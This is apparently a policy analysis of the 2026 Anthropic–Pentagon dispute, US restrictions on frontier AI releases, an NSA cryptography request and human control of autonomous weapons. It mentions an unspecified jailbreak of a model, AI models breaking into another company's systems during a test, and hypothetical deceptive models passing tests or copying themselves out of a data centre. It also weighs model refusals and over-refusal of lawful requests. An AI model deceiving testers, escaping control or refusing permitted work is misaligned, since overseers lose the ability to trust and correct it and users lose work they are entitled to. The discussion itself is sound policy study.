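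On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

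### Whether a refusal could make an operation fail

The appeals majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear that an AI system might stop working when soldiers depend on it, referring to the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Whether this could happen depends on the kind of restriction, and Anthropic uses several kinds.

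A contract term cannot block a model's actions. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. If an officer used Claude for prohibited surveillance, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a leak or a lawsuit. The commercial version of Claude has separate safeguards that can sometimes block a request, but the equivalent safeguard on the military version only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

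Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow broader principles, such as respect for privacy. Trained refusals stay in the model wherever it runs. Refusals based on a broad principle are harder to predict than those based on a list of banned tasks, because a commander has to test the model to see how it will apply the principle.

The court's scenario could therefore result from Claude's training, but the negotiations were about the contract, and deleting the two clauses would not have changed how the deployed model behaved. The government itself said in its filings that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company from designation.

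The two can still reasonably be connected, because a company that cares enough about a limit to give up a contract might also train that limit into its next model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and the Pentagon decides when to replace the old one. This testing reduces the danger but could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers at a July hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like physical hardware. That problem applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's were no riskier than other "black box" AI.

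The two courts also interpreted the same events differently. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin describes a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software supplier, but nobody at Anthropic tried to stop it, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. These incidents could make a military planner uneasy, but neither involved Claude failing in combat.

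The Pentagon and Anthropic both base their cases on AI being unpredictable. Bloomberg Government quotes Katsas as saying in May that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic thinks such a system should not kill without human control, while the majority thinks the Pentagon may refuse to depend on it. Both can be right, but anyone who finds Claude too unpredictable to trust with a few restrictions should also hesitate to let a similar model choose targets alone.

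### Who may say no

Several people, and the model itself, could refuse a military use of AI. Each refusal guards against a different abuse or mistake and creates its own problem:

| Who refuses | What the refusal can prevent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | Carrying out an unlawful order | AI may do the work, so that no soldier receives the order |
| Commander | Acting on a bad recommendation from an AI system | The commander may be the one abusing it |
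| Elected government | Abuses by commanders or companies | It can act slowly, or be the abuser |
| Company | Uses that its model cannot do reliably | Voters cannot remove its leaders, and it may not understand the operation |
| Model | Misuse when no person is there to object | It may misread a lawful request |

A model's refusal can replace a human check that automation removes. Suppose an official wants to use phone records to list everyone who attended a protest. Without AI, this might take a roomful of analysts, any of whom could object or tell a journalist. With a model that complies, the official needs none of them. If the model refuses, the official has to find people willing to help, which makes the abuse slower and easier to expose.

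The same disposition can weaken the commander's control. If a ship's crew asks the model which of 30 approaching drones to shoot down first, it might refuse because the request resembles autonomous targeting. The crew can still fire by hand, but perhaps not in time. The commander has lawful authority, but the system does not do what it should. A system that regularly refused such requests and could not be corrected would be less controllable in the ordinary sense.

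False alarms make this conflict worse when prohibited requests are rare. Suppose a military command sends a model 10,000 requests a day, ten of them for illegal surveillance. If the model refuses 95% of the illegal requests and only 0.5% of the lawful ones, it will block nine or ten illegal requests and about 50 lawful ones. Its users would mainly see it as an obstacle, even though it stops nearly all the abuse. That balance might be acceptable for an office that searches citizens' records but not for an air-defence crew, so it makes sense to set different limits for the two.

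The way a model refuses also matters. If it openly declines and passes the task to a person, a commander can switch to another method, but if it quietly does the work badly, the commander may not find out until the operation fails. The military could require that any refusal be open, and test for this before deployment, without requiring the model to obey every order.

Some of the government's supporters accept that a company may turn down military work. Thayer (2026), whose America First Policy Institute sided with the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* criticises Anthropic's public campaign, but also says that the company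 may decide whom to sell to and that the Pentagon could have quietly found another supplier.

Whether a supplier's limit amounts to a veto therefore depends on how easily the buyer can replace the supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which means Anthropic could not stop the military from doing anything for long. Still, the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and used it in a war in the meantime. If one company had a model far better than the rest, its refusal would give it real power over military policy, and critics who call a supplier's limits undemocratic, a charge Rob Wiblin disputes, would have a stronger case.

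The courts left the underlying question to other branches of government. The appeals majority wrote that balancing the risks is up to the president and the defense secretary, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin had earlier said that disputes over surveillance and autonomous weapons were not for her court to resolve. The Cato Institute agrees and argues that Congress should settle them.

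Congress could meet both sides' stated aims by making Anthropic's two limits law. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then automatically include them. The military would answer to legislators instead of a company, and the limits would apply to every supplier. Without such a law, the executive's own lawyers decide in practice which uses are lawful, at least until a court disagrees.

### What rivals accepted, and the price of refusing

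ABC News reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. Under Hegseth's January order, the standard term for any AI supplier is "any lawful use", so the law and the military's own policies set the limits on military use. Anthropic's terms allowed most military work but added two prohibitions, which the company had no technical means to enforce.

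OpenAI's arrangement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked staff message that Lin's order describes. If the layer can block requests, it could interrupt an operation, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do. Otherwise, it would add little to a promise to obey the law. Because the layer is a technical limit rather than a contractual one, the Pentagon's objection to built-in restrictions would apply more naturally to it than to Anthropic's terms.

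Employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless supported Anthropic in the appeals court in a personal capacity, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. The companies' willingness to sign therefore doesn't show that their engineers considered Anthropic's limits unreasonable, or that everyone with military experience considered them dangerous.

The designation threatened far more of Anthropic's business than its Pentagon contract. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. These were Anthropic's own projections and reports, made while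 it was suing, and the lasting cost is hard to know. The government pointed out that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had already blocked the measures in her case in March.

Other suppliers have reason to be cautious. Trade associations told Lin that contracts had ended, partnerships had frozen, and companies did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. After the appeals ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and increases uncertainty for contractors.

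The risk of a designation could discourage suppliers from setting limits. If a designation would cost a supplier $2 billion, a 10% chance of receiving one means an expected loss of $200 million, equal to the maximum value of Anthropic's agreement. A supplier might then drop a limit that it would have kept if it risked losing only the contract. Or it might avoid military work altogether, leaving it to companies that care less about such limits.

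Anthropic was in a better position to refuse than most suppliers because the government still wanted its technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had started using it. A smaller company with an easily replaceable product could not count on such interest after being called a security risk.

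## When governments restrict AI models for security reasons

In March 2026, the US government called Anthropic a security risk because the company insisted on limiting military use of its models. In June, it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models because officials thought the models' safeguards were too weak. Concern for national security can therefore lead a government to loosen limits on AI or to tighten them. But most of the restrictions the Trump administration imposed in 2026 determined who could use a finished model. They did much less to address loss of control, which can happen inside a company before it releases anything.

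### A voluntary review

Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, to that announcement.

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials design classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen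 their defences. The government's access comes before the release to partners, so if it lasted the full 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for two months, the public would wait about three months.

The order gives instructions to agencies but places no duty on companies. It disclaims any authority to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer covers only one section of the order, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using its existing powers under other laws. The department used those powers ten days later.

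### The export-control letter

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. By Anthropic's account, the department told it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its new consumer model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

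The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Under these rules, officials can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. They had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

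How well the law fits depends on what officials meant to control. A model's weights are clearly technology, but customers never receive them. Customers send requests to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. An answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled technology, but the letter apparently covered all foreign use, including a Canadian's request for help with a wedding speech. It is doubtful that using software remotely is an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls. A model's answers also do not exist until someone asks for them, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says that the bureau in charge of export controls does not count merely potential access to technology as releasing it.

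The stated danger was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. David Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

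CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that some people instead attributed the ban to Anthropic sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company, while others saw it as part of the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth made the second explanation easier to believe by celebrating the ban as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

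Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and the models became available again the next day. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that goods or technology reach someone who should not have them. Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Other developers could conclude that better safeguards may end a ban, but they could not tell how good the safeguards have to be.

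### The request to OpenAI

While that ban was still in force, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

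| | June executive order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | The president's authority over agencies; voluntary for companies | Export controls, by letter to one company | None made public; a request |
| Danger | Advanced hacking ability | Foreign access to a model with a jailbreak | Probably hacking |
| Who decided | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Commerce Department | Trump administration |
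| What ended the restriction | Review lasts up to 30 days | Commerce withdrew its letter after 18 days | The administration approved a broad launch after 12 days |

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats GPT-5.6 as the test of whether the government had singled out Anthropic. OpenAI faced a restriction too, so in that sense it had not. But OpenAI's customers only had to wait for a new model, while Anthropic's customers lost models they were already using.

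### Licensing without a licence

In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis from October, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had argued this at greater length for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where he leads technology policy. In his view, no single step created the system, but the steps reinforce one another. After the government had forced a rival's models off the market, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order.

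Later evidence supports him. In a lawsuit over the review framework, the government listed 28 messages to AI companies that named partners cleared for early access to a covered model, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release, so officials were evidently approving companies' customers five weeks before they finished the framework. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

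A proper licensing system would protect companies better than this one, because they could learn the requirements, apply, and challenge a refusal in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June ban "the worst version" of licensing because it came after release and relied on no formal test or agreed threshold. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that the executive order builds much of what a workable mandatory system would need.

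Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The government imposed the June ban without that assessment or protection.

### What these restrictions miss

Limits on who can use a model help against criminals and foreign attackers, but they do little about what the model does on its developer's own computers. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so restricting customer access would not have prevented the break-in.

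Theo Bearman of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, points out that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and may never release some of them. Bearman wants the NSA to consider these internal models too. Under the executive order, a developer can consult officials while building a model, but the access period is tied to a planned release. If a company finished a model in January, used it for AI research and offered it to partners in June, officials might first see it in May, when the company could already have been using it for four months to help build its successor.

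The government's tests also focus on hacking. Hacking matters for loss of control because a model might need it to escape from a test environment, so testing for it early would be useful. But a deceptive model could get the same score as a dependable one, so the tests would not necessarily show whether a model tends to resist its operators. IAPS also wants officials to consider whether a model could speed up AI research by itself, and whether it could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

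The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety under Biden (such as aligning models with human values) to AI security under Trump (such as protecting AI from cyberattacks). The two sometimes conflict. Rozenshtein notes that the ban on foreign access threatened to exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem the government was worried about.

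Restricting a release doesn't slow AI development much. OpenAI could keep training its next model during the 12 days when most customers couldn't use GPT-5.6. The restriction delayed some of its revenue but gave alignment researchers almost no extra time. RANE warns that limits like these could help Chinese companies sell competing models. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The restrictions on American models lasted only weeks, so most of that growth must have other causes, but it shows that customers have alternatives.

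Even a short restriction can be worthwhile if defenders use the time to repair their systems. CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* warns that they may not have long, because other models may soon have the same hacking abilities. Researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open-weight models, which no American agency can recall.

### Rules that outsiders cannot read

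The White House finished its review framework around 1 August and decided to show it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that this left other companies, researchers and American allies unsure what it contained. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share their models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI needs access to models to test them before release. If the framework prevented that access, a security measure would weaken one of the few public bodies that look for signs of loss of control.

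Secrecy also causes a problem for companies outside the process, because a start-up can't prepare for a test without knowing which models must be tested. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text published.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the Trump administration's AI testing framework. It agrees that frontier models need rigorous testing but wants to know how officials decide which ones to approve, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Later in September, it reached an agreement with the government, but on 30 October officials declined to produce the documents, according to The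 Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Based on Bot Mutiny's account of the refusal letter, officials withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the names of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists.

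Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If officials published the hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the government most. But these risks don't explain why the public can't know which law the framework is based on or how a company can contest a decision. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a threshold for computing power or capability, so developers know whether they face a review.

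Outside experts can't correct a test they know nothing about. If a model passed the government's review and later copied itself out of a data centre, nobody outside government could tell without the test records whether the test had missed the danger or officials had seen a warning and approved the model anyway. AISI published an account of its own agents' attacks on real people that other testing bodies could learn from.

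### The cryptography request

AI progress on the mathematics behind encryption gave officials a reason to intervene before there was any product to release. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on such problems. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

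On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), any further work was to be limited to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but attributed it to the Trump administration and found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. One fear was that China might steal the findings. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

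In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

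The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for disclosing such findings carefully without slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*). She reasoned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement supports her, because if two companies found weaknesses independently, others might as well.

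Whether a pause would help depends largely on how an attacker would get the method. If China could get it only by stealing it from an American company, stopping the work would prevent that. If Chinese researchers would find it themselves within a year, an American pause would mostly leave defenders less sure about which systems to replace first. Telling people to change their encryption without publishing the details of an attack helps in both cases. The NSA did something like this in early December, when it issued a public warning and guidelines for companies, sooner than they had expected.

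The reported request resembles what safety advocates want only in that it would have affected work inside a developer before any release. Its purpose was to keep an attack method from spreading, and OpenAI's models would be no easier to correct or shut down if its staff stopped studying encryption. An agency worried about loss of control would ask about the conditions under which the company trains and runs its models, whatever subject the models are working on.

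### Security agencies as overseers

Security agencies have advantages as overseers of AI. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the strongest models by attacking their safeguards. It can handle secrets that a company would not give to a university laboratory, and the cryptography case shows that companies will bring it alarming findings months before the public hears of them. The government can also act quickly under national-security law. The June letter took two models offline within hours, while Congress had not passed a frontier safety bill by December.

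The June ban also shows how easily a government could abuse this power. Conner imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. Or a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. Officials could do either without lying about the danger. They could find a real jailbreak in both companies' models and act on only one, and secret standards would make the unequal treatment hard to prove.

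Officials may disagree among themselves. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes companies negotiating with many agencies that are sometimes at odds. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the order puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, while agencies with more cyber expertise have consulting roles. The order also involves the White House chief of staff in the review process, which brings a political office close to decisions about individual products.

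Security agencies also want to use the AI capabilities they oversee. Three days after the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum on national-security AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. It directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national-security staff, and requires these systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Still, an agency that is waiting to use a model has a reason to overlook signs that the model behaves badly.

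The conflict is sharper in cryptography, because a code-breaking agency can use a weakness that everyone else would want fixed. The NSA once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use. After someone leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, hackers used the tool in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Limiting cryptography research to a small team that works with the NSA might keep dangerous findings from spreading, but it would also give the agency first use of them.

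These drawbacks are a reason to divide the work rather than exclude the NSA. The agency could test models and report its findings, while a body that doesn't use the models decides whether to restrict them. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such a system could cover training and internal use as well as release. But giving the decision to a civilian department would not be enough by itself, since the June letter came from one, the Commerce Department.

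## Autonomous weapons and the speed of combat

In combat, waiting even a few seconds for a human decision can be dangerous, because an opponent that doesn't wait may fire first. Suppose two armed drones spot each other at the same time. Each needs half a second to aim and fire, but one must also wait three seconds for a distant operator's approval. The other drone will destroy it before the approval arrives.

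If both sides drop the approval, neither gains speed relative to the other, and both lose the three seconds in which someone might have noticed a mistake. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the race models, provided both sides value the chance to catch mistakes more than they value equal speed.

### Three ways to control a gun

Suppose a radar at a military base detects 20 attack drones three kilometres away, flying at 50 metres per second. They will arrive in 60 seconds. The base has one gun, which never misses and needs two seconds to destroy each drone. Left to itself, the gun finishes in 40 seconds. People can control it in three main ways:

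- **Approving each attack** (a human "in the loop"). An operator takes five seconds to examine each drone, and the gun fires at one while the operator examines the next. It destroys 11 drones, and nine reach the base.
- **Supervising with power to stop it** (a human "on the loop"). The gun fires by itself and destroys all 20. An operator who examines the drones in the same order finishes with each one only after the gun has destroyed it. Supervision therefore comes too late to save a friendly drone, but it can stop a faulty gun from carrying on.
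- **Setting limits beforehand** (a human "out of the loop" once the weapon is active). A commander allows the gun to fire for the next hour at any small aircraft that approaches from the east. It destroys all 20 drones, but it would also destroy a medical delivery drone that the commander had not expected.

With a second operator, the base could approve every shot and still destroy all 20 drones with six seconds to spare. Alternatively, one operator could spend ten seconds looking at the whole group and approve a single attack on all of it, which would leave ten seconds to spare. The attacker can respond by hiding the swarm for longer. If the radar detected it only at two kilometres, the gun would need all 40 seconds to destroy the swarm, and a ten-second group approval would let five drones through. How much human control a base can keep therefore depends on its radar, staff and guns as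 well as its policy.

The three methods also depend on communications to different degrees. A drone that requires approval for each attack needs a working link to its operator until it fires. A supervised drone also needs a link, at least to receive an order to stop, while one that operates within preset limits needs none after launch. In Ukraine, where both sides jam radio links, some drones carry software that keeps following a target after the operator has chosen it. Others trail kilometres of optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. Jamming is therefore a strong argument for some autonomy, but the machine doesn't always have to choose the target.

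### When approval stops being a decision

An operator who has to approve too many attacks too quickly may end up approving whatever the computer recommends. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in 2024 that an AI system called Lavender had marked people in Gaza as targets, and that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to check that the target was male. Its sources said the officers knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked targets independently.

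At the reported pace, one officer could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift. If 10% were mistakes, that would be 144 wrong targets. Checking each target's sex would catch almost none of the men wrongly marked, but all 1,440 approvals would still comply with a rule requiring human approval.

Experiments have found that people rely too much on automated advice, a tendency known as automation bias, even when they have more time. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. On the events that the aid failed to flag, volunteers with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Some also followed the aid's advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. The volunteers were students, so trained crews might do better.

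In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course for operators could therefore increase overreliance.

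### Where waiting is worth more than speed

Whether a fast decision is worth the risk of a wrong one depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that letting an attack drone reach the base is 10 times as bad as shooting down a harmless one. The gun should then fire at anything with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being hostile.

Nuclear launch reverses these proportions. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and a president who waits for it to land may lose missiles on the ground. But submarines at sea would survive and could still retaliate. If the harm from losing the land-based missiles is 5 and the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake is 100, launching at once makes sense only if the warning is more than 95% likely to be real. For a country without submarines, whose whole arsenal might be destroyed, the harm from waiting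 might be 80 instead of 5, and the threshold falls to 56%. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make it easier to leave the decision to people.

In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on the way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. An automatic system would have needed a rule for rejecting its own sensor data, and its designers had not foreseen that fault.

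### Whether more autonomy makes a force stronger

Speed helps only if the weapon attacks the right target. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had learned to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that they would probably have seen the classification change if they had waited. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot.

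More human involvement would not have prevented every such disaster. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew, under attack from small boats, believed it was descending towards them. An automated check on the crew might have saved the airliner. In both cases, it would have been better for person and machine to check each other, which takes time and requires the person to be willing to disagree with the machine.

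Machines that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. If an enemy discovers that a certain pattern of paint makes a bus look like a missile launcher to one drone, the trick may work on all 1,000 drones with that software. Soldiers make mistakes too, but an enemy would find it harder to fool 1,000 of them in the same way.

Fast mistakes on both sides can start a war that neither government chose. Suppose two rival navies program their patrol drones to fire on any drone that locks a targeting radar onto them. A faulty sensor reports a lock, one drone fires, and the other side's drones fire back within a second. If headquarters needs 30 seconds to learn what has happened, the exchange may be over before any officer can stop it. In a RAND Corporation wargame reported in 2020, the speed of autonomous forces led to inadvertent escalation. One wargame cannot show how often this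 would happen, but it supports delaying the first shot in a crisis, even if later shots are automatic.

Commanders also want limits on autonomous weapons because they need to predict what the weapons will attack. If a commander sends 50 drones to hunt vehicles over a valley for two hours and can't predict which vehicles they will attack, friendly convoys have to stay out of the valley. A weapon that attacks only tanks, in a marked area, for 20 minutes leaves the commander much freer to move friendly forces. Unpredictability was also Anthropic's reason for refusing to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. Autonomy helps most against fast, easily recognised targets such as incoming missiles, and least where civilians, friendly troops or a nervous rival are nearby.

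### What American policy requires

The main published US policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon kept the quoted phrase from the 2012 version, and CNAS (2023) calls it a centrepiece of the American position at the UN. The Arms Control Association objects that the directive never clarifies what level is appropriate.

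The Pentagon defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a drone sent to find and destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people still cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

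Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials must verify, among other things, that:

- the weapon can finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for more instructions;
- tests cover realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures;
- operators can understand the weapon, switch it on and off, and see what state it is in;
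- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

The policy makes exceptions where speed matters most. Supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles, crewed or uncrewed, from sudden or overwhelming attacks do not need the senior reviews if they select only equipment, not people, as targets. The gun in the swarm example would qualify, but a similar gun that selected people climbing the base's fence as targets would need both reviews.

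The deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews for any weapon when the military need is urgent. The general requirement for human judgment still applies after a waiver, but officials no longer check whether the weapon meets it. Commanders are most likely to ask for a waiver during a war, when they have the least time to test for faults.

The directive also defines reducing failures in military terms, as bringing unintended attacks down to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. It does not require avoiding all risk by never firing. This is reasonable for an army, but it leaves officials to decide how many mistakes to accept in exchange for a faster weapon.

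The policy does not cover autonomous cyber weapons or mines. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* adds that the policy does not bind police, border agencies, or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Because it is a departmental policy, not a statute, the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each existing command runs operations in a region, such as the Pacific, or a field, such as space. The new one would spread autonomous and robotic systems through all the services in what Hegseth called the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous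 Warfare Command’*). A four-star officer would lead it, and Congress would have to approve it.

Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up its own component of the command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets early deadlines for the project and a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

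The plan does not by itself reduce human control. Under the 2023 directive, combatant commanders must use autonomous weapons as the reviewers approved them and may not modify them to avoid the rules. A single command could also help by training operators to one standard and collecting reports of failures that separate services might not share.

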